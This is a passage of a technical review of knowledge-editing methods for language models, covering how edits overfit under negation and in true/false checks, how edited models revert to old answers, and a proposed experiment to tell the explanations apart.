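| AdaEdit | 97.4 | 76.3 | 97.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 64.8 | 80.8 | 66.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 63.4 | 93.0 | 79.6 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 84.6 | 87.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
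| NAMET | 98.4 | 70.2 | 97.8 | 81.4 | 93.2 | 73.0 | 88.2 | 78.5 |
| PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 97.0 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 64.8 |
| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.6 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.4 | 81.9 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 66.9 | 97.0 | 75.6 | 65.0 | 52.2 | 66.2 | 65.0 |

After positive edits, Llama completed 67% to 77% of negated queries with the new answer. After negative edits, it gave the target for 76% to 86% of positive queries, so an edit that denied a false claim usually made the model assert it. The word "not" does lower the score after positive edits, by 20 to 31 points on Llama and 13 to 23 on Qwen, which is more than the marginal difference Liu and colleagues describe.

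Here are the lowest and highest scores among the editors on the other three datasets. The row for Qwen on MQuAKE excludes AlphaEdit because the paper's table omits that result.

| Model and dataset | is / is | is / is not | is not / is not | is not / is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |
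| Llama, WikiCounterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |
| Qwen, zsRE | 62.8–96.5 | 53.2–89.4 | 35.8–94.6 | 36.0–93.2 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 38.2–72.4 | 25.7–54.4 | 24.3–68.4 | 28.6–64.2 |
| Qwen, WikiCounterfact | 6.4–61.6 | 2.2–14.8 | 11.3–47.9 | 4.0–42.4 |

WikiCounterfact is an exception, and the paper describes it badly. According to the paper's text, the wrong answers are usually more frequent on this dataset, but its tables show far fewer of them. Weaker edits can't fully explain this. On Llama, MEMIT's WikiCounterfact edits and EMMET's MQuAKE edits succeed about equally often (77.5% and 77.9%), yet the model repeats the target under negation in 6.2% of cases after the MEMIT edits and 52.4% after the EMMET edits. So the claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong.

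An appendix also scores the edits by whether the target is more probable than the old answer, which it is on more than 90% of Llama's negated CounterFact queries. This result is hard to interpret without figures for the unedited model. Before the edit, "Darrieux's mother language is not English" is true and "is not French" is false, so a model that handled negation perfectly would already prefer "English" as the completion.

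All four combinations keep the subject and the relation the same, so they can't show which of the two the edit attached to. An edit that linked "English" to the whole phrase "mother language of Danielle Darrieux" and ignored only the "not" would give the same results as one that linked it to her name alone. Evidence for a subject shortcut has to come from prompts that keep the subject but change the relation. The negation test shows only that the edit depends little on whether the sentence affirms or denies the fact.

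### The same fact with a different answer word

In the usual tests of an edit's success, the right answer is always the edit target, so a model can pass by producing that word whenever the subject comes up. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the edited models to act as strict fact-checkers and judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The right reply is "True", which the edit did not train the model to say.

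This table shows how many percentage points the true-or-false accuracy fell below the exact-match score on the edit prompt. A minus sign means the true-or-false accuracy was higher. CF is CounterFact and WCF is WikiCounterfact.

| Editor | Qwen: CF | zsRE | WCF | MQuAKE | Llama: CF | zsRE | WCF | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 54.1 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 11.4 | 59.5 |
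| AlphaEdit | 54.8 | 35.1 | 25.2 | −2.6 | 19.1 | 23.3 | −0.4 | 57.9 |
| EMMET | 60.5 | 38.8 | −3.9 | −35.9 | 50.9 | 30.8 | 1.0 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 56.1 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 16.6 | 63.9 |
| NAMET | 56.9 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 56.4 | 36.3 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 63.6 |
| PMET | 55.7 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 56.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| PRUNE | 60.6 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 34.0 | 30.5 | 15.6 | 64.6 |
| RECT | 58.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 55.7 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 15.4 | 64.3 |
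| MEMIT-LTI | 36.8 | 14.1 | −12.4 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 73.8 |

Accuracy is lower in 67 of the 72 comparisons, often much lower. With MEMIT's CounterFact edits, Qwen produces the new answer 93.4% of the time but endorses the new fact only 37.3% of the time. Learn the Inference, which is meant to make an edited model behave like one that has read the fact in its prompt, doesn't help here. On Llama, accuracy drops further with it than with plain MEMIT on all four datasets.

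The scoring makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. Suppose a model calls 20 of 100 statements true before the edits. Afterwards it calls 16 of those 20 true, along with 48 of the other 80. Its plain accuracy is 64%, but the paper's method leaves out the 16 and gives 48 out of 84, or 57%.

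An unedited model scores zero under the same rule, so MEMIT's 64.6% on Llama and CounterFact means that the edits changed nearly two-thirds of the counted verdicts from false to true. A link that only produced the word "English" after Darrieux's name wouldn't obviously have this effect.

But the edits could also have made the model more likely to say "True" about anything. Every statement in the test should get the reply "True", so the test lacks the negative cases that Liu and colleagues find missing elsewhere. EMMET's result on Qwen and MQuAKE looks suspicious for this reason, because the model produces only 38.2% of the new answers but calls 74.1% of the new facts true, while the other editors score between 12% and 17%. A misprint is also possible. Testing the edited model on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", which should now be false, would help show whether it says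 "True" regardless of the statement.

The comparison also assumes that judging a statement is about as hard as completing it. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged only 66% to 78% of ordinary statements correctly on three tasks, even with background text to check them against. Those statements came from a hallucination test and may be harder to judge than a sentence about someone's mother tongue.

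Multiple-choice questions give a similar result. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to choose between the old answer, the new one and "uncertain". In generation, the model gave the new answer to 78.0% of the questions after editing with AlphaEdit, and to 72.5% and 58.5% after editing with two other methods. All three edited models gave it much less often when choosing among the options. The test was probably harder because it used questions on which the unedited model strongly favored its old answer. The result still supports the view that an edit can make a model give the new answer in one format but not in another.

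### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues think these failures follow from the goal of editing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An editor looks for a small change to the weights that makes the model produce the target after the edit prompt.
2. This objective specifies when to say "English" but never when not to say it.
3. Neural networks contain shortcuts that have nothing to do with meaning. In an adversarial attack, a little noise added to a picture of a panda can make an image classifier output "gibbon", although the picture still looks like a panda.
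4. Editors concentrate on the token and layer where a change steers the output most effectively, usually the last token of the subject. The cheapest solution is then a link from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the words in between.
5. The usual tests reward that link, because the target is always the right answer.

They conclude that precision and a full grasp of the meaning are conflicting goals, and that this puts the whole approach in doubt.

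In the second step, Liu and colleagues set aside the part of the locate-then-edit objective that is meant to preserve the model's outputs for other inputs. That part doesn't include sentences about the edited fact in which the target is wrong, so the premise still holds for the sentences the argument is about.

The third and fourth steps are an analogy that the experiments don't test directly. An attacker keeps the change small so that the picture looks the same to people, while an editor does so to protect other facts. If small changes caused the shortcut, larger ones should reduce it, but on EVOKE, loosening the limit on fine-tuning made overfitting worse. The narrow objective therefore seems a better explanation than the precision of the change, though it allows the shortcut without requiring it.

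### How unedited models handle "not"

Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on negated queries, which is the most serious gap in the experiment. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues had already documented language models' trouble with negation in *This is not a Dataset* (2023), using about 400,000 sentences, most of which contain a negation.

Recent models still sometimes give the same answer to a question and its negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked unedited models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The table shows how often models that answered the ordinary question correctly repeated that answer for the negated one. PopQA is a collection of factual questions.

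| Unedited model | Same answer, PopQA | Same answer, RippleEdits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% |

Dividing the second Llama column of the CounterFact table by the first shows that, after positive edits, Llama repeated 68% to 79% of the answers it had learned. This range lies between the two figures for unedited Llama. The comparison is rough because the models and the wording of the questions differ, but it suggests that an edit that perfectly imitated an ordinary, well-known fact would often fail the test too.

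Unfinished sentences, the format used for CounterFact edits, cause the same problem. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. Llama-3.1 favored the right answer on 50.5% of the negated prompts and 95.2% of the positive ones, and Qwen2.5 did so on 57.6% and 93.5%. Adding "not" shifted the balance toward the right answer in at least 95% of cases on every model they tested, but the shift was often too small to make that answer the more probable one. Disabling attention in the later layers raised Llama's score on negated prompts to 67.8%, so some of that attention was counteracting the negation.

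An edit could make this weakness worse. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and editing gives the new answer a very high probability. In Gemma 3-12B, negation works partly by weakening attention to the word that calls up the answer. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the answer. Extra attention to an edited subject would counteract this weakening, though that is an inference, since neither group tested edited models.

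The negative edits are harder to attribute to the model's prior behavior, because an unedited model would seldom give "English" as Darrieux's mother tongue. The edit must have caused most of those answers. The edited layer can't distinguish "is" from "is not" when both come after her name. Later layers could, but unedited models already separate the two poorly, and raising the probability of "English" after either phrase will tend to raise it after the other.

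#### Stating the fact in the prompt

Another useful control, which the paper doesn't include, would be to put "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English" in an unedited model's prompt and have the model complete "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not". If it also wrote "English", the edit would be no worse on this test than stating the new fact in the prompt.

The closest evidence comes from *Negation Neglect*, in which Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on documents that tell a false story and repeatedly warn that it is false. In one story, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The trained models answered a wide range of questions as if he had won, although models given the same documents in the prompt recognized the claim as false. This looks much like the result of the negative edits, but in a far larger model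 and without locate-then-edit. It suggests that negated statements are hard to teach through weight changes in general.

### Whether negative examples would fix it

An edit with "is not English" doesn't give the model a negative example in the sense that matters. It still trains the model to produce "English", only after a different word. A real negative example would penalize "English" where it is wrong. A simple version would add a second term to the search for the target vector:

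L = −log P(English | "… is") − μ log(1 − P(English | "… is not"))

The second term, weighted by μ, grows as "English" becomes more likely after "is not". Liu and colleagues didn't try anything like this. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for other relations by adding extra facts to MEMIT's edits, and this reduced overfitting.

Training on negation does help unedited models. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated PopQA questions with four methods. One of them, their own ALiT, amplifies the change that "not" already makes to the model's predictions until another answer becomes more likely than the original. The margin is larger when the model was more confident in the original answer.

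| Training (PopQA, %) | Answer changed under "not" | New answer of the right kind | Variety of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 |
| Unlikelihood training | 100.0 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

The simpler methods taught the model new shortcuts. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the wrong answer, much as the extra term above would. After it, nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the prompt called for one. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give a few stock replies after "not". When the original answer was the reply it gave most often, the model changed its answer in only 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training.

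ALiT also improved results on five other benchmarks, from 46.9% to 85.0%. Its success shows that the failure isn't a fixed property of these models, but nobody has shown that the improvement would last after an edit. Negation is also only one way to make the target wrong, so an edited model could answer every "is not" query correctly and still give "Steve Jobs" as the year Microsoft was founded.

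### What this means for precise editing

The negation and true-or-false tests are good evidence that nine editors with similar objectives produce answers that depend too much on surface cues. To show that precise editing can't work, Liu and colleagues would need to show that no small weight change could do better. Causal Path Alignment and DiKE also change only a small part of the model and already keep more of the subject's other facts than MEMIT does, though neither has been tested on negation.

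Fine-tuning, a less precise method than editing, seems to teach facts more thoroughly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The fine-tuned model used the claim when it wrote code for a smart oven, and its answers usually stayed consistent with such claims when another model argued against them. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test, but it had to insert a description of several paragraphs one sentence at a time, which it was not designed to do.

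Even with this training, Slocum and colleagues had to teach the model when the fact was irrelevant, so they put a tag in front of each synthetic document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model mentioned the false claim too readily in reply to unrelated questions.

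## The link with the old answer returning in other contexts

The opposite failure is reversion, in which an edited model gives the old answer again when the wording or context changes. A model edited to name Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder might go back to naming Bill Gates if the question follows a sentence about Windows. The same editing methods cause both overfit and reversion.

There are three possible explanations:

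1. A narrow cue causes both failures. The edit responds to one pattern of activity in the model, which depends mostly on the subject's name. The model gives the new answer whenever the pattern occurs, whatever the question, and loses the answer when the context disturbs the pattern.
2. The new answer competes with an old fact that the edit never erased. The edit's signal is strong enough to beat the right answers to other questions, but it loses when the context strengthens the old fact.
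3. The failures are separate and merely occur in the same models.

An example with invented scores shows how competition could produce both failures. The model gives whichever answer has the higher score.

| Prompt | Competing answer | Its score | Score of "Steve Jobs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Microsoft? | Bill Gates | 5 | 8 |
| The same question after a sentence about Windows | Bill Gates | 9 | 8 |
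| When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 | 4 | 6 |

The edit would have to be more than 1 point stronger to produce the new answer despite the sentence about Windows, and more than 2 points weaker to keep the answer about the founding year unchanged. No single strength meets both conditions, so competition predicts a trade-off between reversion and overfitting.

With a narrow cue, the sentence about Windows would instead change the key at "Microsoft", so the edited layer would return only part of the edit. "Steve Jobs" would fall to, say, 4, while "Bill Gates" stayed at 5. The share of the edit that the key receives (α in ROME's equations) would be well below 1, whereas under competition it could stay close to 1.

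### How often the old answer returns

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one after a prefix chosen to provoke it. They used three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer (Wiki), the old answer repeated several times (Rep), and a question containing the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" (Que). Their main metric is

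OM = E[f′(a ⊕ x) = o]

Here f′ is the edited model, a is the prefix, x is the prompt, ⊕ joins the two texts, and o is the old answer. OM is the share of prompts on which the model gives the old answer, and lower is better.

The table shows their results for CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out r-ROME, a variant of ROME. The paraphrase and same-relation scores are for the edits in the Wiki test.

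| Editor (%) | Paraphrase | Same relation, other subject | OM, Wiki | OM, Rep | OM, Que |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80.51 | 52.37 | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 65.25 | 47.63 | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
| ROME | 94.92 | 85.08 | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 94.07 | 86.10 | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 85.59 | 90.00 | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.90 | 88.98 | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

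AlphaEdit's edits all succeeded on the plain prompt, yet the model went back to the old answer in 72.53% of the Wiki tests. Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so this figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary edits fail. They did not use AlphaEdit or PMET to choose the cases, which makes the high rates for those two methods more striking. The sample is also small. The Wiki percentages are consistent with 91 prompts from 59 edits, so AlphaEdit's figure is 66 out of 91, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

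The prefixes also name the old answer, so some of the apparent reversion may be ordinary copying, which also affected unedited models on CounterFact+.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, test edits in conditions closer to ordinary use. They precede the edit prompt with a sentence containing a word related to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. For example, after an edit that makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the sentence might mention FIBA, the international basketball federation.

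| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Rare word related to the new answer | 88.0% |
| Common word related to the old answer | 88.0% |
| Rare word related to the subject | 82.2% |
| Rare word related to the old answer | 72.7% |

A rare word related to the old answer causes a drop of 18 points, compared with 3 for one related to the new answer. If the drop came only from changing the context, the two words should cause similar drops. The difference therefore favors competition as the explanation, unless words related to the old answer also change the subject's key more.

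Park and colleagues also found some evidence that the edit depends on a narrow cue. They compared the model's internal vectors for the same fact after different prefixes. The vectors were further apart after a MEMIT edit than before it, so editing had made the model's handling of the fact more sensitive to context.

Their remedy, CoRE, puts combinations of the subject, old answer and new answer before the edit prompt during the search for the target vector. It also penalizes differences between the model's internal vectors in these contexts. This made the edited model more likely to keep giving the new answer after a distracting sentence. However, the new answer is still correct for every training prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added rewordings for which the new answer was also correct to MEMIT's search, overfitting got worse. CoRE might therefore reduce reversion but increase overfitting.

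### Two causes inside the model

To find out where reversion arises, Xie and colleagues ran edited models on the plain prompt but replaced the vector at one token in one layer with the vector from a run that included the prefix. The replacement mattered at two positions: the subject's last token in the earlier layers, where it made the new answer less likely, and the prompt's last token in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

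They propose a cause for each effect. At the subject, the prefix slows the build-up of the new answer, roughly between layers 5 and 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the old answer still ranks below the new one there. In later layers, certain attention heads bring the old answer to the end of the prompt.

Switching off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer reduced reversion but did not eliminate it. In Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.17% to 35.58%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.49% to 20.71%. Results were similar for the other models and for MEMIT.

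The slower build-up at the subject is consistent with a narrow cue, and the later heads are consistent with competition. But the heads might just be copying the old answer from the prefix, in which case they would be little evidence of what the model still knows. An experiment on unlearning, where researchers train a model to forget facts, makes copying less likely. Xie and colleagues used trained suffixes, which need not contain the answer, to make a Llama model with 3 billion parameters give forgotten facts again. Removing the components of its attention heads that most strongly promoted those answers cut the answers' average probability from 53.95% to 28.97%. This test used only 50 samples, and the models had been trained to forget facts rather than edited.

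Overfitting involves the same two positions, but this is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because ordinary recall takes much the same route.

### What happens in two-hop questions

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested both steps of two-hop questions on GPT-J. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer for the tallest building in the world to the Eiffel Tower. The right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" is then France, but an overfitted model answers "Eiffel Tower".

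They counted the questions the model answered correctly (C), then counted again after removing the intermediate answer from its output (C′). The share of otherwise correct answers that the intermediate answer displaced is (C′ − C)/C′.

| Layers edited | C | C′ | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8% |
| 10 | 69 | 113 | 38.9% |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7% |
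| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 71 | 114 | 37.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23 | 52 | 55.8% |

The highest figure, 55.8%, comes from the researchers' own variant of ROME, which writes the same fact into six layers. Ordinary ROME, which edits one layer, ranges from 6.7% to 38.9%. The six-layer edit also does a lot of general damage, with a pass rate of 17.0% on questions about other subjects, compared with 76.3% for a layer-5 edit. The accuracy the paper gives for the six-layer edit works out to about 56 correct answers out of 240, not 23, so the two results must use different questions or scoring.

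When the edit changed the second step of a two-hop question, the new answer often failed to appear. In one example, the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the right answer to the same question is now Spain. After layer-5 edits, the model gave the new answer to 79.7% of direct questions but only 3.9% of two-hop questions. This is probably because the two-hop question doesn't contain the name "Burj Khalifa". The model has to work out the building first, and by then it may be past layer 5, where the edit is.

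This is strong evidence that the edit depends on a narrow cue. The model has the new fact but can't use it when the subject's name is missing. But the accuracy scores don't show how many wrong answers were the old answer, so some of these failures may not be reversions.

With six layers edited, the model answered 39.8% of these two-hop questions correctly, up from 3.9%. In the tests that edited the first step, the same change raised the share of displaced answers from 29.8% to 55.8%. Making the edit available in more places reduced one failure and increased the other, although the two tests used different edits.

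He and colleagues also found that the old answer stayed among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 46% of cases. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the old knowledge. The figure alone is weak evidence for this. If the answer to a prompt is a language, most of the top ten tokens may be languages, and an old answer such as French could be among them by chance. A better test would compare the old answer's rank with those of other plausible wrong answers.

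### Whether the old fact survives the edit

Holmov and colleagues tried to bring the old answer back by switching off some of the edited weights. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with an entry for each weight in the edited matrix Ŵ, and replaced the matrix with

Ŵ ⊙ K

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry, so each zero removes a weight. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits together. The training made the old answer more probable than the new one, while limiting the number of weights removed and keeping the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

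On GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the layer's weights and reversed 82% of 1,700 unseen edits. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one. By a stricter test, the model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 77% of cases. The masks for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed 79% and 68% of unseen ROME edits.

In the two-dimensional example from the account of ROME, such a mask removes the new output without restoring the old one. The edited matrix, [[0, 0], [3, 1]], turns the subject's key (1, 0) into the new output (0, 3). Removing the 3 changes the output to (0, 0), not to the old output (1, 0). If a real model gives the old answer after such a change, another part of the model must be supplying it, though the edited layer might still supply some of it because in practice the mask leaves most of that layer in place.

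Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each layer's attention output promoted the answer. The edits had greatly increased this contribution in later layers, and the mask removed most of the increase. The later feed-forward blocks changed much less. They conclude that the extra attention suppresses the old fact. But their measure combines how strongly a head attends with what it copies, so a stronger signal at the subject could produce the same result without extra attention.

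They also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, which cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. This suggests that most edits depend on the masked weights. Masking the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer in general.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, provide better evidence that the old facts survive, because they didn't change the edited weights. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors to place before a prompt, then tested it on 1,000 others. With this prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07% of the held-out facts, averaged over three models and five editors. With a prefix of ordinary tokens, which a user could type, the match rate was 49.0%.

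The prefix can't have stored the answers to facts outside its training set. It could make common answers more likely, since CounterFact reuses many of them (the 1,700 test facts of Holmov and colleagues have only 204 different old answers), but guessing probably doesn't explain an 80% match rate. The edited models must still hold most of the old facts. This doesn't show that competition causes reversion, because the prefix comes before the subject and could also work by changing the subject's key until the edit no longer takes effect.

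A failed edit does not always bring back the old answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined models that received further training after an edit. In one example, the edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia", and after the extra training the model answered "London". Models that lost an edit often answered with a more common word of the same kind. Further training differs from a change of context, however, because it changes many of the model's weights.

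### Several edits to the same subject

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied edits that change several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. These facts share a key, so the MEMIT-Merge editor they examined searches for a single target vector that produces all the new answers. The edited model then completes the sentences used for the edits with the new answers, but often fails when a user asks for the same facts in a question or instruction.

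They explain this failure with two distances. The tolerance radius R is the largest random disturbance to the target vector at which the model still gives the new answer in more than a set share of trials, such as 90%. The activation deviation D measures how far a new wording moves the edit's output:

D = ‖ΔW(k̃ − k₀)‖

Here ΔW is the weight change, k₀ is the subject's key in the original sentence, and k̃ is its key in the new wording. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R averaged 92.9 for single edits but 23.3 for several edits to one subject. D averaged 26.1, just above the smaller radius of 23.3. Liu and colleagues conclude that the new wording moves the activations out of the region where the edit holds.

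Part of the deviation comes from C, the matrix that locate-then-edit methods use to protect other keys. In the earlier example, with k* = (1, 1) and C diagonal with entries 9 and 1, a key (a, b) receives a share 0.1a + 0.9b of the edit. If C is the identity matrix, the share is 0.5a + 0.5b. Changing b by 0.1 changes the share by 0.09 in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. The protection makes the edit more sensitive to changes in directions that existing keys rarely use, which is one way a cue can become narrow.

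When Liu and colleagues replaced C with the identity matrix, D fell to 17.4. Their full method, RoSE, also trains the edit on several kinds of wording. Qwen scored 86.7% with RoSE on questions phrased as instructions, compared with 75.5% with MEMIT-Merge, while the locality score barely changed.

The comparison of D with R is not conclusive, because R uses random disturbances, while a new wording moves the output in a particular direction and could do more or less harm than a random disturbance of the same size. The account also doesn't explain reversion after a single edit, which has a radius of 92.9, unless the context moves the output more than three times as far as a new wording does. The tests scored only whether the new answer appeared, so some of the failures may not have been reversions.

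### How well each explanation fits

Competition between the old and new answers best explains why the old one returns. The old facts are still in the model, and sentences related to them do the most harm to an edit. But the fact that "Bill Gates" is still in the model doesn't explain why it answers "Steve Jobs" instead of 1975 when asked what year Microsoft was founded. Only the strength of the new answer, which is often far above normal, could link the two failures. Holmov and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 4.5% before editing and gave the new ones 87% after ROME edits.

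If strength is the link, editors that overfit more should revert less. In Xie and colleagues' results on Llama, the editors that did the least harm to answers about other subjects generally reverted most, which fits this prediction. Across all seven editors, the rank correlation between the same-relation score and OM in the Wiki test is about 0.9. The pattern doesn't hold on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where fine-tuning and AlphaEdit both reverted in 53.57% of the Wiki tests despite same-relation scores of 26.00% and 92.31%. Questions about other subjects are also a poor measure of overfitting for locate-then-edit methods.

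Stating the new fact in the prompt involves a similar trade-off. Cohen and colleagues found that this method preserves far more of the subject's other facts than ROME does. But *SAKE* (2025) tested edits with prompts that cast doubt on the new answer or suggest the old one, and it describes such prompts as the method's main weakness.

A narrow cue explains overfitting better than competition does, because the edited layer retrieves the same vector for every question that starts with the subject's name. It also explains why the new answer disappears when a two-hop question doesn't name the subject. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a related problem in models trained on passages of text. The models recalled new facts poorly when asked a question on its own, but did better when the original preceding text was restored, even though that text didn't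 contain the answer. Liu and colleagues' negation tests also suggest that edits respond to surface cues, but the tests can't show whether the cue was the subject.

These studies don't show that ordinary reversion happens because the subject's key has changed, since none of them reports α for prompts on which the old answer returned. Both explanations could also be true. The cue would determine how much of the edit reaches the later layers, and competition would determine whether that is enough to produce the new answer.

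It is still unclear whether the failures are separate, mainly because no published study seems to measure both on the same edits. Xie and colleagues come closest, but their locality test uses other subjects. Reversion might also just be language models' ordinary tendency to follow their context, which would affect facts learned in training as well as edited ones.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

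A suitable experiment would make about 1,000 ROME edits, one at a time, and test each edit for both failures. It would measure overfitting with same-subject prompts that begin with the subject's name, such as "Microsoft was founded in the year". To measure reversion, it would put a sentence before the edit prompt that relates to the old answer but doesn't name it, as in the tests by Park and colleagues. Using a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much harm any extra context does.

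For each prompt, the researchers would record the probabilities of the old, new and correct answers, along with α at the subject's last token. A low α on prompts where the old answer returned would suggest a narrow cue. If α stayed close to 1 on those prompts, the edit must have reached the later layers but been outweighed there, which would support competition.

They could also vary the strength of the edit without repeating the search for a target vector, by using the weights

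W + t(Ŵ − W)

where t = 0 gives the original model, t = 1 the ordinary edit and t = 2 an edit twice as strong. The edit's contribution on any prompt is then proportional to tα. Under competition, raising t should reduce reversion and increase overfitting. With a narrow cue, it should also increase overfitting but do little for prompts where α is close to zero.

Raising t would make the new answer more likely on most prompts even if the failures were separate, so the researchers would also need to compare different edits at t = 1. If strength links the failures, the edits that overfit most should revert least. If the failures are separate, there should be little or no correlation between overfitting and reverting.

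Researchers should also test unedited models in the same contexts, using facts the models learned in training. For example, a sentence related to another company founder could precede a question about who founded Microsoft. If unedited models failed to give the learned answer as often as edited models failed to give the new one, reversion would need no special explanation.

An easier first step would be to test existing remedies for each problem on the other problem. Researchers could run the contexts from Park and colleagues on models edited with Learn the Inference or Causal Path Alignment, and EVOKE's same-subject prompts on models edited with CoRE. If competition explains the link, models edited with methods that reduce overfitting by weakening the edit should return to the old answer more often, and those edited with CoRE should overfit more than those edited with MEMIT.
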